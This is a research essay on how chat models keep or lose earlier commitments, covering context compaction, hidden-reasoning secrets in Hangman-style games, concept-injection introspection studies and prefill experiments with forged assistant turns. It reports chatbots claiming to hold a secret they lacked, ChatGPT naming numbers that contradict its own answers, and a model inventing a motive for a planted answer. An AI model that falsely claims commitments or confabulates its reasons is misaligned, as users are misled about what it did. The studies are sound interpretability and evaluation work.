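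These rules affect experiments that swap an earlier answer for its opposite. On the newest Claude models, changing one message invalidates all the hidden reasoning after it. Anthropic's system then either rejects the request or, if the programmer prefers, drops that reasoning. An experimenter might therefore end up comparing a model that has its reasoning in the original conversation with one that lacks it in the swapped version. She can avoid this by removing the reasoning from both versions, but ordinary users may never encounter the model in that condition.

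### When old turns are cut or summarised

Sixty exchanges of 400 words each come to about 32,000 tokens. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, its larger models accept up to a million tokens, so an ordinary conversation about a library would fit easily. Longer sessions, such as days of work on a programming project, can run out of room. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the input grows, so a model may fail to use an old statement long before the system removes it.

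One remedy is to drop the oldest text first, which Anthropic says chat products such as Claude.ai may do. Turn 4 would then be among the first text removed. If the assistant had repeated its view on fines at turn 30, that paraphrase might still be available at turn 60. "As I said earlier" would then refer to a remark that was no longer in the model's context, and the model would have only the paraphrase to work from. The user could probably still scroll up and read the original.

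Another remedy, called compaction, replaces the older turns with a summary. A good summary of turn 4 might read "The assistant opposed late fines because they keep poor borrowers away". A shorter one might read "The assistant opposes library charges". A model given the shorter summary would have good grounds to oppose hiring out the meeting room to companies, because the summary contains a broad verdict and no reason. The model could then misrepresent its earlier answer even though it followed the summary faithfully.

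A summary can also omit later changes. If the assistant had withdrawn its turn 4 remark at turn 20, a summary that mentioned only turn 4 would restore a commitment the assistant no longer had. In Hamblin's terms, the summary gives the model a commitment store that it can no longer check against the original turns. Agreement between turn 4 and turn 60 after compaction is therefore partly evidence about how well the system summarised the dialogue.

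### A game that needs a secret

The host in a game of Hangman has to choose a word, keep it secret and answer every guess to match it. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) used this game in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* to study what a chat model can retain without writing it where the user can read it.

They start by defining a public-only chat agent. Let xₜ be the user's message in round t, yₜ the agent's reply, and Hₜ = (x₁, y₁, …, xₜ, yₜ) the public history. A public-only agent draws each reply from a distribution that depends only on that history and the new message:

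yₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ₋₁, xₜ).

A chat model whose hidden reasoning disappears after each turn is an agent of this type. The agent must privately choose a secret s from a set D and then answer by a fixed rule R(s, Hₜ₋₁, xₜ). In Hangman, D is a dictionary, and R gives the positions of the guessed letter in the secret word.

Baldelli and colleagues require the agent to stick to one secret without giving it away early, which they state as two conditions. "Hidden-state consistency" means that every reply equals R(s, Hₜ₋₁, xₜ) for a single fixed secret s. "Public underdetermination" means that at least two secrets remain compatible with the history until the rules of the game settle which one it is. They prove that no public-only agent can guarantee both.

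To prove this, suppose the visible pattern is "boa_", the secret could be "boat" or "boar", and the player guesses t. The agent must answer yes if the secret is "boat" and no if it is "boar". But the public history is the same in both cases, so the agent has the same probability of answering yes in both, and that probability cannot be both 1 and 0. Sampling does not help, because an agent that answered yes half the time would be wrong half the time whichever word was the secret.

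To test real models, Baldelli and colleagues stopped each game after four turns and continued it in several separate copies. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its secret. In each of five others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word. All five words fit the game so far, and one was the word the model had revealed. The model passed if it answered yes to that word and no to the other four. It also failed if it had already revealed the secret in the public conversation. Shanahan and colleagues had noticed that regenerating the last reply in twenty questions could change the object, and this procedure tests for such changes systematically.

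The models also played a patient with a hidden illness while a medical student asked about symptoms. Each model played each game 50 times in every setup. The table shows the percentage of runs that passed when the system discarded the hidden reasoning, when it kept all of it, and when it instead gave the model a private notepad to rewrite at every turn.

| Game and setup | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
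|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, reasoning discarded | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Hangman, reasoning kept | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Hangman, private notepad | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |
| Diagnosis, reasoning discarded | 2 | 26 | 12 | 14 |
| Diagnosis, reasoning kept | 66 | 54 | 16 | 82 |
| Diagnosis, private notepad | 70 | 96 | 18 | 56 |

In Hangman, the same models went from almost always failing to usually passing once they could see what they had written to themselves. Discarding the reasoning also matched the recommended use of the two GPT-OSS models, because OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells programmers to drop it once the model has given a final answer. The notepad usually held fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of the length of the full reasoning.

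In the diagnosis game, Qwen3 32B passed only 16 percent of runs with all its reasoning available. Baldelli and colleagues report that it tended to name the illness openly, which breaks the rules of the game but is not a failure of memory. They also tested four commercial and academic memory systems, which store and retrieve facts from the conversation. Their conclusion that these systems did no better than the plain models holds for Hangman, where the systems scored between 0 and 14 percent. But in the diagnosis game, one of them raised GPT-OSS 120B from 26 to 50 percent, close to the 54 percent it reached with all its reasoning.

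Without a secret, different models failed in different ways. GPT-OSS 20B usually denied every candidate, while GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed several words in Hangman. In an informal trial of commercial chatbots in November 2025, Gemini 3 displayed a summary of its reasoning, which showed that it chose "galaxy" in the first turn. When the player asked whether the word had an A, it reasoned from "jungle" and answered no. ChatGPT and Claude also played as if they had a word. When Baldelli and colleagues pressed them, all three chatbots admitted that they did not have one. Newer versions of these systems that keep their reasoning could do much better, as the open models did.

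### A word the model would pick again

The theorem is narrower than its wording suggests. The proof treats "boat" and "boar" as two situations the agent might be in, with the same transcript in both. But the definition of consistency requires only that all the replies fit a single secret. Suppose a model's weights lead it to pick "boat" whenever a user opens the game with the same words. It answers yes to t because "boat" has a t, and at the next turn it picks "boat" again without having stored it. Before the guess of t, someone reading the transcript cannot tell whether the secret is "boat" or "boar". This model meets both conditions, although its replies depend only on the public text.

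The proof's conclusion is that consistency "must fail for some secret". The model in this example would fail for "boar", but it never picks that word. The argument rules out a public-only agent holding a secret that the transcript and the weights don't determine, such as a word drawn at random from the dictionary. The secret in the example is also weak, because anyone with access to the same model could open a game the same way and ask for the answer.

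Real models are somewhat like this. Kocakir and Ugurdag cite Baldelli and colleagues for "strong mode collapse" in the secrets that models choose, meaning that the same few choices recur. But a model would have to be very predictable to pass the Hangman test this way. Even if it chose "boat" nine times in ten whenever it had to think of a word afresh, all six copies of the game would use "boat" only about 53 percent of the time (0.9⁶). These models scored 2 to 12 percent on Hangman, so they were far less predictable than that.

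A model that had not chosen a secret illness could pass the diagnosis test by luck. If it said yes to each candidate independently with probability p, it would pass with probability p(1 − p)⁴, which is at most about 8 percent. GPT-OSS 120B passed 26 percent of its diagnosis runs without its reasoning, which this kind of luck is unlikely to explain. The symptoms already mentioned may have pointed to one typical illness, which the model then chose again in several copies.

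The theorem's limits matter more for opinions than for games. The choice between "boat" and "boar" is arbitrary, so a model that has lost its choice cannot recover it by reasoning. But a model with a learned tendency to oppose late fines does not have to store that view between turns, because it can reach it again. The theorem is a problem only for the hidden parts of a view that could easily have gone the other way.

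### Five games of bulls and cows

In bulls and cows, the host thinks of a five-digit number with no repeated digits, and the player tries to guess it. After each guess, the host says how many digits are in the right place (marked +) and how many belong elsewhere (marked −). If the secret is 12345, the guess 12385 scores +4 and the guess 45987 scores −2. There are 27,216 possible secrets if the first digit cannot be zero, few enough for a computer to list the ones that still fit after every reply.

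Kocakir and Ugurdag played five number-guessing games against ChatGPT's voice mode on 26 November 2026. ChatGPT claimed each time to have picked a number. A laptop read guesses aloud in Turkish, each one a number that fitted all of ChatGPT's answers so far. In every game, ChatGPT eventually gave an answer that no number could satisfy together with its earlier ones. This first happened at turns 4, 5, 5, 7 and 6, respectively. In the fourth game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, but when the laptop guessed 73685, ChatGPT scored it +2 rather than confirming it.

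When the player gave up and asked for the number, ChatGPT named a number in four of the five games, and each number contradicted at least four of its own answers. In the fifth game, it said it had forgotten. The sample is very small, covering one account, one language and one day, and a voice assistant has less time to think than a text model. The games are still informative because Kocakir and Ugurdag could identify the exact turn at which each game became impossible.

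ChatGPT did not need a secret number to avoid these contradictions. At each turn, it could have picked any number consistent with its earlier answers and scored the guess against that. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a host that does this, choosing no number in advance and using only the information in the transcript. The host never contradicts itself, and their simulated player needed an average of 5.92 guesses to beat it, exactly as many as against a host with a real secret number. Having no secret number meant that ChatGPT had to work out its answers from the transcript, but it got them wrong because it failed to infer what its earlier answers implied.

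Even rare mistakes of this kind add up over a game. In the simulations, a host that respected the history on 95 percent of turns still contradicted itself in 12 percent of games. A host that ignored the history contradicted itself by turn 5 in 79 percent of games. ChatGPT's results fitted a host that respected the history on about 30 percent of turns, but with only five games, any rate up to 60 percent was plausible.

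A simulated host that never chose a number could still answer consistently throughout a guessing game, so no single game could reveal that it had no number. Baldelli and colleagues' test could reveal this, because separate copies of the game would end with different numbers. A user who wanted proof in an ordinary game would need something outside the conversation. Kocakir and Ugurdag propose that a separate program choose the number, score the guesses and publish a coded fingerprint of the number before the first guess, so that the user can check at the end that the two match.

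### Spoken and unspoken commitments

A commitment the model stated in a reply remains available to it as long as the words stay in the input, whatever happens to the cache or the hidden reasoning. The model may still fail to apply the commitment, as ChatGPT did with its own scores. If the system has not cut or summarised turn 4, a user can fairly hold the assistant at turn 60 to the remark it made there about late fines.

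An unspoken commitment lasts only if the system has kept private text that records it, or if the model would reach it again from the conversation. Suppose the user asks at turn 60, "When you opposed late fines, did you mean to rule out charges for damaged books as well?" The model may have considered damaged books in its hidden reasoning at turn 4 and set them aside. It can check that reasoning if the system kept it, but otherwise it can only estimate what it would have meant. The estimate may well be good, because it comes from the same weights, but the model has no record to check it against.

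An experimenter can measure how much the private reasoning contributes by making many copies of a conversation in which the system has kept it. In each copy, she asks the model what the assistant meant to rule out at turn 4. She then asks the same question in copies with the reasoning removed. If the answers agree with one another only when the reasoning is present, the model needed it to determine what the assistant meant. If they agree just as well without it, the visible words and the model's learned tendencies were enough.

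## Whether a model can tell its own earlier words from inserted ones

Suppose a programmer typed turn 4 of the library conversation by hand, so that the assistant seems to have opposed late fines although the model never wrote that. At turn 60 the user asks whether the assistant really meant it. A librarian handed forged minutes of a meeting could object that she never said that, because she remembers the meeting. If a model accepts any words that appear in its turn, it is reading a record rather than remembering a decision, and its consistency with turn 4 is little evidence of what it would have decided there.

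A model could detect a forged turn from regularities in the writing, without recalling what it wrote. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models, calls this "amnesic authorship attribution". A model could also compare the turn with its own earlier prediction. By the end of the user's question, it has computed a prediction of how its reply will begin. The cached activations that carry this prediction stay available even if someone else writes the reply, so the model might detect a forged reply that does not match it.

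Neither method works if the programmer types exactly what the model would have written and there is no hidden reasoning to consult. The model's input is then the same as in a genuine conversation, so it must be equally likely to say the words are its own.

Imperfect forgeries can be hard to catch too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model would have opposed late fines 60 percent of the time and supported them 40 percent of the time, and that the programmer always inserts support in the model's usual wording. The model does best if it disowns every statement of support and accepts every statement of opposition. It then catches all the forgeries but also disowns 40 percent of its genuine answers, so its average accuracy is 80 percent. The best possible accuracy falls as the forger's choices get closer to the model's own.

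### Four criteria for introspection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) sets four conditions that a model's description of its internal state must meet to count as introspection. Lindsey works at Anthropic and tested its Claude models.

The first condition, accuracy, is that the model's description of its state is correct. The second, grounding, is that the description depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because it learned the phrase in training meets the first condition but not the second.

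The third condition, internality, requires this causal influence to run inside the model rather than through the words it has produced. A description does not count if someone could infer it from the model's earlier outputs. In one of Lindsey's examples, a user has tricked a model into ignoring its safety training, and the model notices this from its own strange replies. Its report is accurate, and it is also grounded, because the replies would have been normal if the model had been in its normal state. But the report fails the internality condition because anyone with the transcript could have drawn the same conclusion.

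Most of what an assistant says about its earlier turns fails this condition. If it says at turn 60 that it seems to care a lot about poor borrowers, it may well be right, but the user could have concluded the same thing by rereading the conversation. Rereading hidden reasoning also fails, because that reasoning is still a written record that the model produced one sampled token at a time, even though the user may not be able to see it.

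Internality requires the model's report to draw on its activations, not only on what the words mean. It does not require the model to have information that nobody else could obtain. Anyone with the weights could recompute the activations from the transcript.

Lindsey's last condition is that the model must represent the state as its own before describing it. Suppose an experimenter asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating it to say "love". The model may begin with the usual "I am thinking about" and then add "love" only because of the stimulation, without having first represented a thought about love. Lindsey could not test this condition directly.

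### A word forced into the model's turn

To find out whether models use earlier activations to judge their own words, Lindsey showed them a sentence and asked which word came to mind, then filled in the answer himself with a random word. For example, the sentence might be about a crooked painting and the answer "bread". In the next turn he asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models usually replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

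This reply does not satisfy internality, because any reader can see that "bread" is a strange response to a crooked painting. Lindsey therefore kept the words the same and changed the activations. He recorded a model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about bread, and subtracted its average activations for other words. The result is a concept vector, a list of numbers that roughly represents bread. He then added this vector to the activations at the sentence about the painting, before the forced word, a technique called concept injection.

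Lindsey repeated the test with 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and another model judged whether each reply disowned the forced word. When a concept matching the forced word was injected before that word, Claude Opus 4.1 more often said it had intended the word. Lindsey compared these trials with trials that had no injection or an unrelated concept, whichever led the model to disown the word less often. Injecting the matching concept later, when the model was asked whether the word was an accident, did not have a similar effect.

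Once Opus 4.1 had accepted a word, it invented an explanation of why the word had come to mind. In one example the explanation was so odd that the model backed away from it.

The transcript was the same with and without the injection, so the change in verdict cannot have come from the text. The model must have used its activations from before the forced word. This is the best evidence that a model can check its words against something like an earlier intention, although the experiment works by giving the model a false intention.

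It is less clear that the injected vector acts as an intention. It may instead make the sentence seem related to bread, so "bread" would be a reasonable answer whatever the model had been about to say. Lindsey checked that the models could still copy out the sentence, so they had not misread it, but the sentence could have suggested bread to them without containing the word. He acknowledges that his vectors may carry meanings he did not intend, and that a model could be consulting anything between the raw words and a finished plan.

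The experiment also involved a single word in the turn just before the question, so it does not show whether a model could do the same for a paragraph it wrote 56 turns earlier. Of the models he tested, Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, and many others showed it more weakly.

### The dispute over concept injection

Most of the criticism of concept injection concerns another of Lindsey's experiments, in which he told models that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether they detected one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models reported one. The successful reports came before the model had mentioned the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words.

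Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated this experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. Depending on the layer where they injected the concept, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 4 to 54 percent of its coherent replies, but it named the right concept in at most 14 percent. Three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came after about 43 words at one of the layers. When the experimenters stopped injecting at the end of the prompt, the model detected the injection almost as often but mentioned the concept much less often, especially at later layers.

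They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, likewise found that detecting an injection and naming it rely on largely separate mechanisms.

An alarm of this kind could help a model reject a forged turn 4, but it would not show what the model would have said instead. It also does not fully explain the forced-word experiment, where the matching concept reduced apologies more than an unrelated one did, so the content of the injection mattered.

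Another objection is that injection simply makes models more likely to say yes. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. The same injections pushed it towards yes just as strongly when it was asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment as when it was asked whether it detected an injection. The two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 across 40 settings, so the model's apparent accuracy of up to 97 percent was no evidence of detection.

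Lindsey had run a similar check on Claude and found no rise in yes answers. Lederman and Mahowald also found little general shift toward yes in their large models, but yes answers did rise when the false question resembled the real one. At one setting, Qwen answered yes in 29 percent of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16 percent when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported real injections more often than this at the same layers, so Lederman and Mahowald still think part of the effect is genuine. But they have lost confidence in their earlier claim that the models have direct access to the injection. That claim rested on models reporting injections in themselves more often than in another model, and much of that difference disappeared when the two prompts were similar in length.

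Macar and colleagues answer the objection that injections work only by pushing the model along a single "yes" direction. If that were true, whenever the difference between two concept vectors, A − B, pushed towards yes, B − A would push towards no. They tested 1,000 pairs of concepts that Gemma 3 27B was good at detecting, and in 23 percent of pairs both differences led the model to report an injection. A push towards yes may contribute to these reports, but it cannot fully explain them.

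Their results also suggest that the ability comes from post-training. The base version of Gemma reported an injection at least as often when there was none (about 42 percent of the time) as when there was one. In a second family of models, the ability appeared only after training on people's preferences between two answers, not after training on sample dialogues.

Asking where an injection occurred avoids the problem of yes-answers. Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked Llama which one. Llama was right up to 88 percent of the time, against 10 percent by chance. But Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, showed that this task may be easier than it seems. They trained a simple external classifier on the activations of OLMo 3 32B to identify which of nine sentences had been altered. Early in the model's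 training, the classifier was right 98 percent of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the classifier was right 37 percent of the time. An injection leaves an easily detected trace in the activations, so a model could learn to report it without any wider access to its own processing.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes experiments that put models into a "pain" state. The state changed the models' behaviour, and researchers could still decode it at the point where the answer formed, but the models reported it at most 2.2 percentage points more often than in matched controls. So even if a model can tell that a forced word was unexpected, it might not be able to report much else about how it reached an earlier answer.

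The objection that the model merely tends to answer yes is fairly weak against the forced-word experiment, because the question offered two alternatives and the matching concept had to come before the word to have its effect. The objection that the model may only be noticing an anomaly is harder to answer. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports that models cannot reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a change to their input. A forged turn is a change to the input, so a model could reject it from a general sense that something does not fit.

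### How a model reads its own writing

A model can also react to its own writing without mentioning it in its output. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured this reaction with entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability the model gives each possible next token. Entropy is near zero when one token has almost all the probability, and about 1.8 when six tokens are equally likely.

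Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web pages. Chat replies may be easier to predict, so Asvin G. and Lindsey made a fairer comparison. They had five models answer the same 20 questions, then presented all the answers to each model as its own. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on the other models' answers. The base version of Llama showed no such difference. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion weights, and 0.1 to 0.4 in models with about 70 billion.

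A forged turn can therefore make a model less certain about what to write next, even if its replies never dispute the turn. The model need not remember what it wrote for this to happen. Its own text consists mostly of tokens to which it assigned high probability, and Asvin G. and Lindsey found that unsurprising input leads to more confident output. When they altered the model's internal representation of surprise, the entropy of its output changed accordingly. Text by someone else that was just as predictable to the model might therefore make its output about as confident as its own text does.

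*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) found that the same Llama model can recognize its own writing from a sentence or two, but describes this as recognition of the Assistant character. The further a persona was from the Assistant in the model's activations, the less often the model identified that persona's text as its own (r = −0.88). Inserted text that imitates the Assistant's usual voice might therefore go undetected.

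### Replacing the question in the cache

Asvin G. and Lindsey also looked for plans that a model forms before it starts to write. They sampled 50 replies to each of eight open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". For every request, the post-trained model's replies covered far fewer topics than the base model's. The researchers then forced the reply to begin with a different topic, such as "Haggis is". The post-trained model's predictions for the rest of the reply were less certain than when the same opening followed a request to describe haggis. This was true for all eight requests, and the base model showed the reverse.

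They infer that the post-trained model has settled on a topic before it writes its first word. But as with the words in Hangman, the model may only strongly favour one topic without having stored a choice.

In their main experiment, they told Llama there was a 50 percent chance that researchers had written the start of its reply, and asked it to answer the question and then decide whether researchers had written that part. After the reply was complete, they replaced the keys and values cached for the user's question with those from a different question, leaving the reply and its cached activations unchanged.

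In one version, the model had answered "Think of a food" freely, and the replacement came from "Describe haggis". After the replacement, the model wrongly concluded that researchers had written its opening. Asvin G. and Lindsey could produce this error in all eight domains, although the best moment for the replacement varied.

In the other version, researchers really had written the opening. They tested the five domains in which the model reliably noticed this, where it gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. When they replaced the cached question with one that matched the opening, that probability fell sharply.

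| Domain | Forced opening | Probability of the verdict "prefilled" after the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Food | "Haggis is" | below 0.01 |
| Sport | "Hockey is an" | below 0.01 |
| Chemical element | "Mercury is a" | 0.16 |
| Art form | "Sculpture is a" | below 0.01 |
| Technology | "Artificial intelligence" | below 0.01 |

The replacement worked even when the experimenters made it just before the model began to analyse its reply. The model therefore seems to make the comparison when asked, rather than marking a forged opening while reading it. The comparison also does not depend on the representation of surprise that affects entropy. Applying only the part of the change that involved surprise left the verdict the same, while applying everything else flipped it.

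The experiment shows that the model's verdict depends on the cache, but not that the cache supplies a plan. Asvin G. and Lindsey think the cached question holds the model's intended topic, which the model compares with the reply's topic. But the cache also holds the question itself, so after the replacement, a reply about pizza follows what looks internally like a request to describe haggis. A model that only checked whether the reply fits the question would classify that reply as forged and accept "Haggis is".

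A cleaner test would use two open questions that mean the same thing but that the model usually answers differently. If it usually answered "Think of a food" with pizza and "Pick a food" with ramen, the experimenter could swap the two questions' caches. Either answer would fit either question, so a change in the model's verdict on whether the answer was its own would be much better evidence that it consults what it had planned to say.

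### A fabricated preference

These experiments changed the model's activations, which ordinary users cannot do. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) changed only the transcript. They wrote 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as whether indie games are better than blockbuster games. They asked each model every question in seven wordings and kept only those it answered the same way every time. This left between 346 and 673 questions for each of the eight models, with 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

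In the version closest to the library conversation, they fabricated a complete earlier turn in which the assistant argued for the option the model does not prefer. The user then asked for one final answer. Afterwards, they asked the model whether it had written all of the earlier assistant text or someone had inserted some of it, and required an immediate reply. They recorded how often the model detected the forgery and how often it reverted to its usual preference.

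Opus 4.5 flagged only about 9 percent of these fabricated turns and never flagged an untouched one. In 28 percent of trials it returned to its usual preference without flagging anything, and in 4 percent it flagged the turn but kept the fabricated preference. In more than 60 percent it neither flagged the turn nor returned to its usual preference, and so adopted the opposite of the opinion it had given seven times out of seven.

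Detection was more common when the researchers tampered with reasoning instead. They started Opus 4.5's reply with visible text in which it seemed to be reasoning towards the wrong option. It flagged 35 percent of these cases and reverted in 49 percent. But nearly all its explanations for flagging them mentioned the unusual format, so this is poor evidence that it recognised that the reasoning wasn't its own.

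The correlation between detecting a forgery and reverting was only 0.08 across all models and types of tampering. When another model reworded the inserted text without changing its argument, the odds of detection rose about fivefold for Opus 4.5 and 23-fold for Claude Haiku 4.5, but the rewording had no consistent effect on reverting. Reverting depended mainly on whether the inserted text opposed the model's usual preference. This follows partly from how reverting is measured, since a model that abandoned an inserted answer it already agreed with would be abandoning its own preference.

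A model that reverts therefore need not have noticed anything. It may just consistently prefer indie games. In one trial, the fabricated turn expressed a preference for an open-plan workspace. Opus 4.5 switched to a private nook and explained, "My first answer leaned toward what sounds good socially." It rejected the opinion but accepted the earlier answer as its own and supplied a motive for it.

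The wording of the detection question made a large difference. Wang and colleagues measured detection with balanced accuracy, which averages the share of forged turns the model flags and the share of genuine turns it accepts. Guessing scores 50 percent. With the standard question, Opus 4.5 was close to chance on fabricated turns. It reached about 70 percent when they let it reason first, or explained how such tampering works and what to look for.

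Of 400 explanations Opus 4.5 gave for flagging a fabricated turn, 69 percent mentioned a style unlike its own, 50 percent a contradiction between its answers, and 44 percent a claim to tastes or experiences that it does not have. Another reader familiar with Claude could have used the same clues. If the model did rely on these clues, it was judging the text as an outside reader would, and its success does not meet Lindsey's internality condition.

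### Newer models and kept reasoning

None of these experiments with inserted words used the leading commercial models of late 2026. The newest models in the preference benchmark are Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and the cache experiment used the considerably older Llama 3.1. Detection may have improved since then. The largest differences in Wang and colleagues' results came from how they asked, so a fair comparison would have to ask old and new models the same questions.

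Newer systems that keep hidden reasoning between turns give a model another way to detect a forgery. If a programmer inserts a fabricated turn 4 among genuine turns, it may be the only answer without reasoning. If the programmer can change the answer while leaving the original reasoning in place, the two may contradict each other. Wang and colleagues switched reasoning off when they tested fabricated turns, so their results do not show whether models notice these signs.

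An experimenter could insert the same forged remark about late fines into two copies of the library conversation, one with the model's private reasoning from all the other turns and one with none. If the model rejected the remark only in the first copy, it would be relying on that reasoning. That would still not be introspection in Lindsey's sense, but it could keep the model from defending the forged remark over the next 56 turns.

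## How seeing its earlier answer changes a model's next one

A model that accepts a forged turn as its own might still answer the next question as it would have without that turn. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked several models the same question twice to measure how much seeing the earlier answer affects the next one. A version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026.

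### The same question, with and without the first answer

Most of the questions were about the latitude of a city. For example, the model had to choose a letter to say whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. The main model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, answered correctly about three quarters of the time. Kumaran and colleagues measured its confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen letter, rescaled to match how often it was right.

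They then showed the model the question again, followed by a second message. In half of the conditions, the model could see its first answer, such as "My answer is b". In the other half, "xx" replaced the letter, so the model had no access to its first answer. This can't be done with people, who remember an answer they have just given. The second message also described another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50 and 100 percent. This adviser agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or had its own answer replaced by "xx". The adviser was fictional, so the experimenters could choose its advice. Gemma answered each of 2,000 questions in all 36 combinations of these conditions.

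| Advice | Answers changed, first answer hidden | Answers changed, first answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 12% | 0% |
| Agrees | near 0% | 0% |
| Disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

The figure of about 12 percent, which follows from the others in its column, means that Gemma repeated its first answer about 88 percent of the time without seeing it. Most of its consistency therefore came from its weights and the question. When the first answer was visible and no advice was given, Gemma kept that answer in all 12,000 trials.

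Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, psychologists' term for people's tendency to favour an option because they have chosen it. Seeing its answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a bias because Gemma had answered at once, from the same question and the same weights, so the answer gave it no new evidence about the city. If a model had reasoned at length before its first answer and the system had then removed that reasoning, it would make sense for the model to give the answer some weight. This may explain part of the effect in OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers. The model changed 42.6 percent of its answers when they were hidden and 18.1 percent when they were visible.

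GPT-4o rarely changed an answer it could see unless an adviser disagreed. Without advice, it changed 0.7 percent of visible answers and 35.2 percent of those hidden from it. When the adviser disagreed, it changed 83.8 percent of visible answers and 87.9 percent of hidden ones.

Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of the experiment on models from 2026.

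### How much disagreement should count

Bayes' rule gives the confidence that a model should have after hearing the adviser. Suppose it starts with confidence p in its answer, and an adviser who is right with probability r picks the other option. Its new confidence should be

p′ = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r].

If a model is 80 percent confident in b and an adviser with 70 percent accuracy says a, the model's confidence in b should become p′ = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63. The model should keep its answer but be 17 percentage points less confident in it.

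When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell after disagreement by an average of 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule. In this example, its confidence would fall by about 43 points, to 0.37, and it would switch its answer to a. After agreement, Gemma's confidence changed by 1.1 times the ideal amount, which is close to correct.

Under the formula, a model should give up its answer only when the adviser's accuracy r is higher than the model's own confidence p, because otherwise the new confidence p′ stays at or above one half. Gemma switched far too readily. When the adviser was 60 percent accurate, it gave up most hidden answers in which its confidence was below 0.92. When the adviser was 50 percent accurate, which is no better than a coin toss and should have had no effect, the threshold was 0.77.

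Showing Gemma its first answer partly corrected its overreaction to criticism. After disagreement, its confidence was on average 0.30 below the ideal when the answer was hidden and 0.09 above it when the answer was visible. In the larger Gemma 3 27B, confidence went from 0.34 below the ideal to less than 0.01 above it. Seeing the answer happened to raise confidence by about as much as the overreaction lowered it. Two errors that cancel out may therefore make a model that stands by its earlier answer look as though it has weighed an objection sensibly.

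### A planted wrong answer

Gemma might have kept its visible answers by copying the letter without using the question again. If so, it would keep a wrong letter as readily as a right one. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by having the model choose the even number from two two-digit numbers, a task easy enough for it to get right every time. In some trials, they replaced the answer in the model's turn with the wrong one.

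Gemma changed the planted wrong answers 74.5 percent of the time and its own correct answers 8.8 percent of the time. These averages include trials with advice, so the advice may also help explain why it kept a quarter of the wrong answers. But a model that only copied the earlier answer would have treated right and wrong answers alike, so Gemma must have gone back to the question in most trials.

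This rules out constant copying, but not copying when the model is unsure. If Gemma had copied its earlier letter in a quarter of all trials and worked out the answer afresh in the rest, that would roughly fit the result for planted answers. But on the latitude questions without advice, it would then have changed about 9 percent of its visible answers (three quarters of the 12 percent it changed when they were hidden), and it changed none. So if Gemma did copy, it did so much more often on questions it found hard. We cannot tell from its answers alone whether it did this or anchored, meaning that it reconsidered the question but leaned towards the visible answer.

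Kumaran and colleagues also argue that copying could not explain the rise in confidence. This argument is less convincing because they measured confidence as the probability of the letter after the words "My final answer is:". An attention head that copies b from "My answer is b" earlier in the text could make b more probable in the final answer, even if the model was no surer about the city.

A planted error can also be much harder to resist than it was in the even-number task. In *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Qwen3-8B complete maths problems, of which it normally solved 90.2 percent. After each problem, they inserted an assistant turn that gave a wrong result, usually off by one, as the outcome of a "checked calculation". When they then asked for the final answer, accuracy fell to 33.0 percent. Solving a maths problem takes more effort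 than spotting an even number, and the requests also differed. Kumaran and colleagues told their model that it could change its answer, whereas Lin and colleagues only asked for the answer "now".

Another possible explanation of Gemma's bias is that models rely more on text in the transcript than on information stored in their weights. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues invented cities with four-letter names and listed 400 of them with their latitudes in the prompt, so that the evidence and the earlier answer were both in the text. The model still changed its answer less often when the earlier answer was visible (17.2 percent) than when it was hidden (33.2 percent).

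### An answer attributed to another model

Kumaran and colleagues next told the model that the first answer came from a different language model of similar size. The bias disappeared. The model changed 33.2 percent of visible answers and 31.3 percent of hidden ones, a difference easily explained by chance. They conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency rather than from anchoring on any visible answer.

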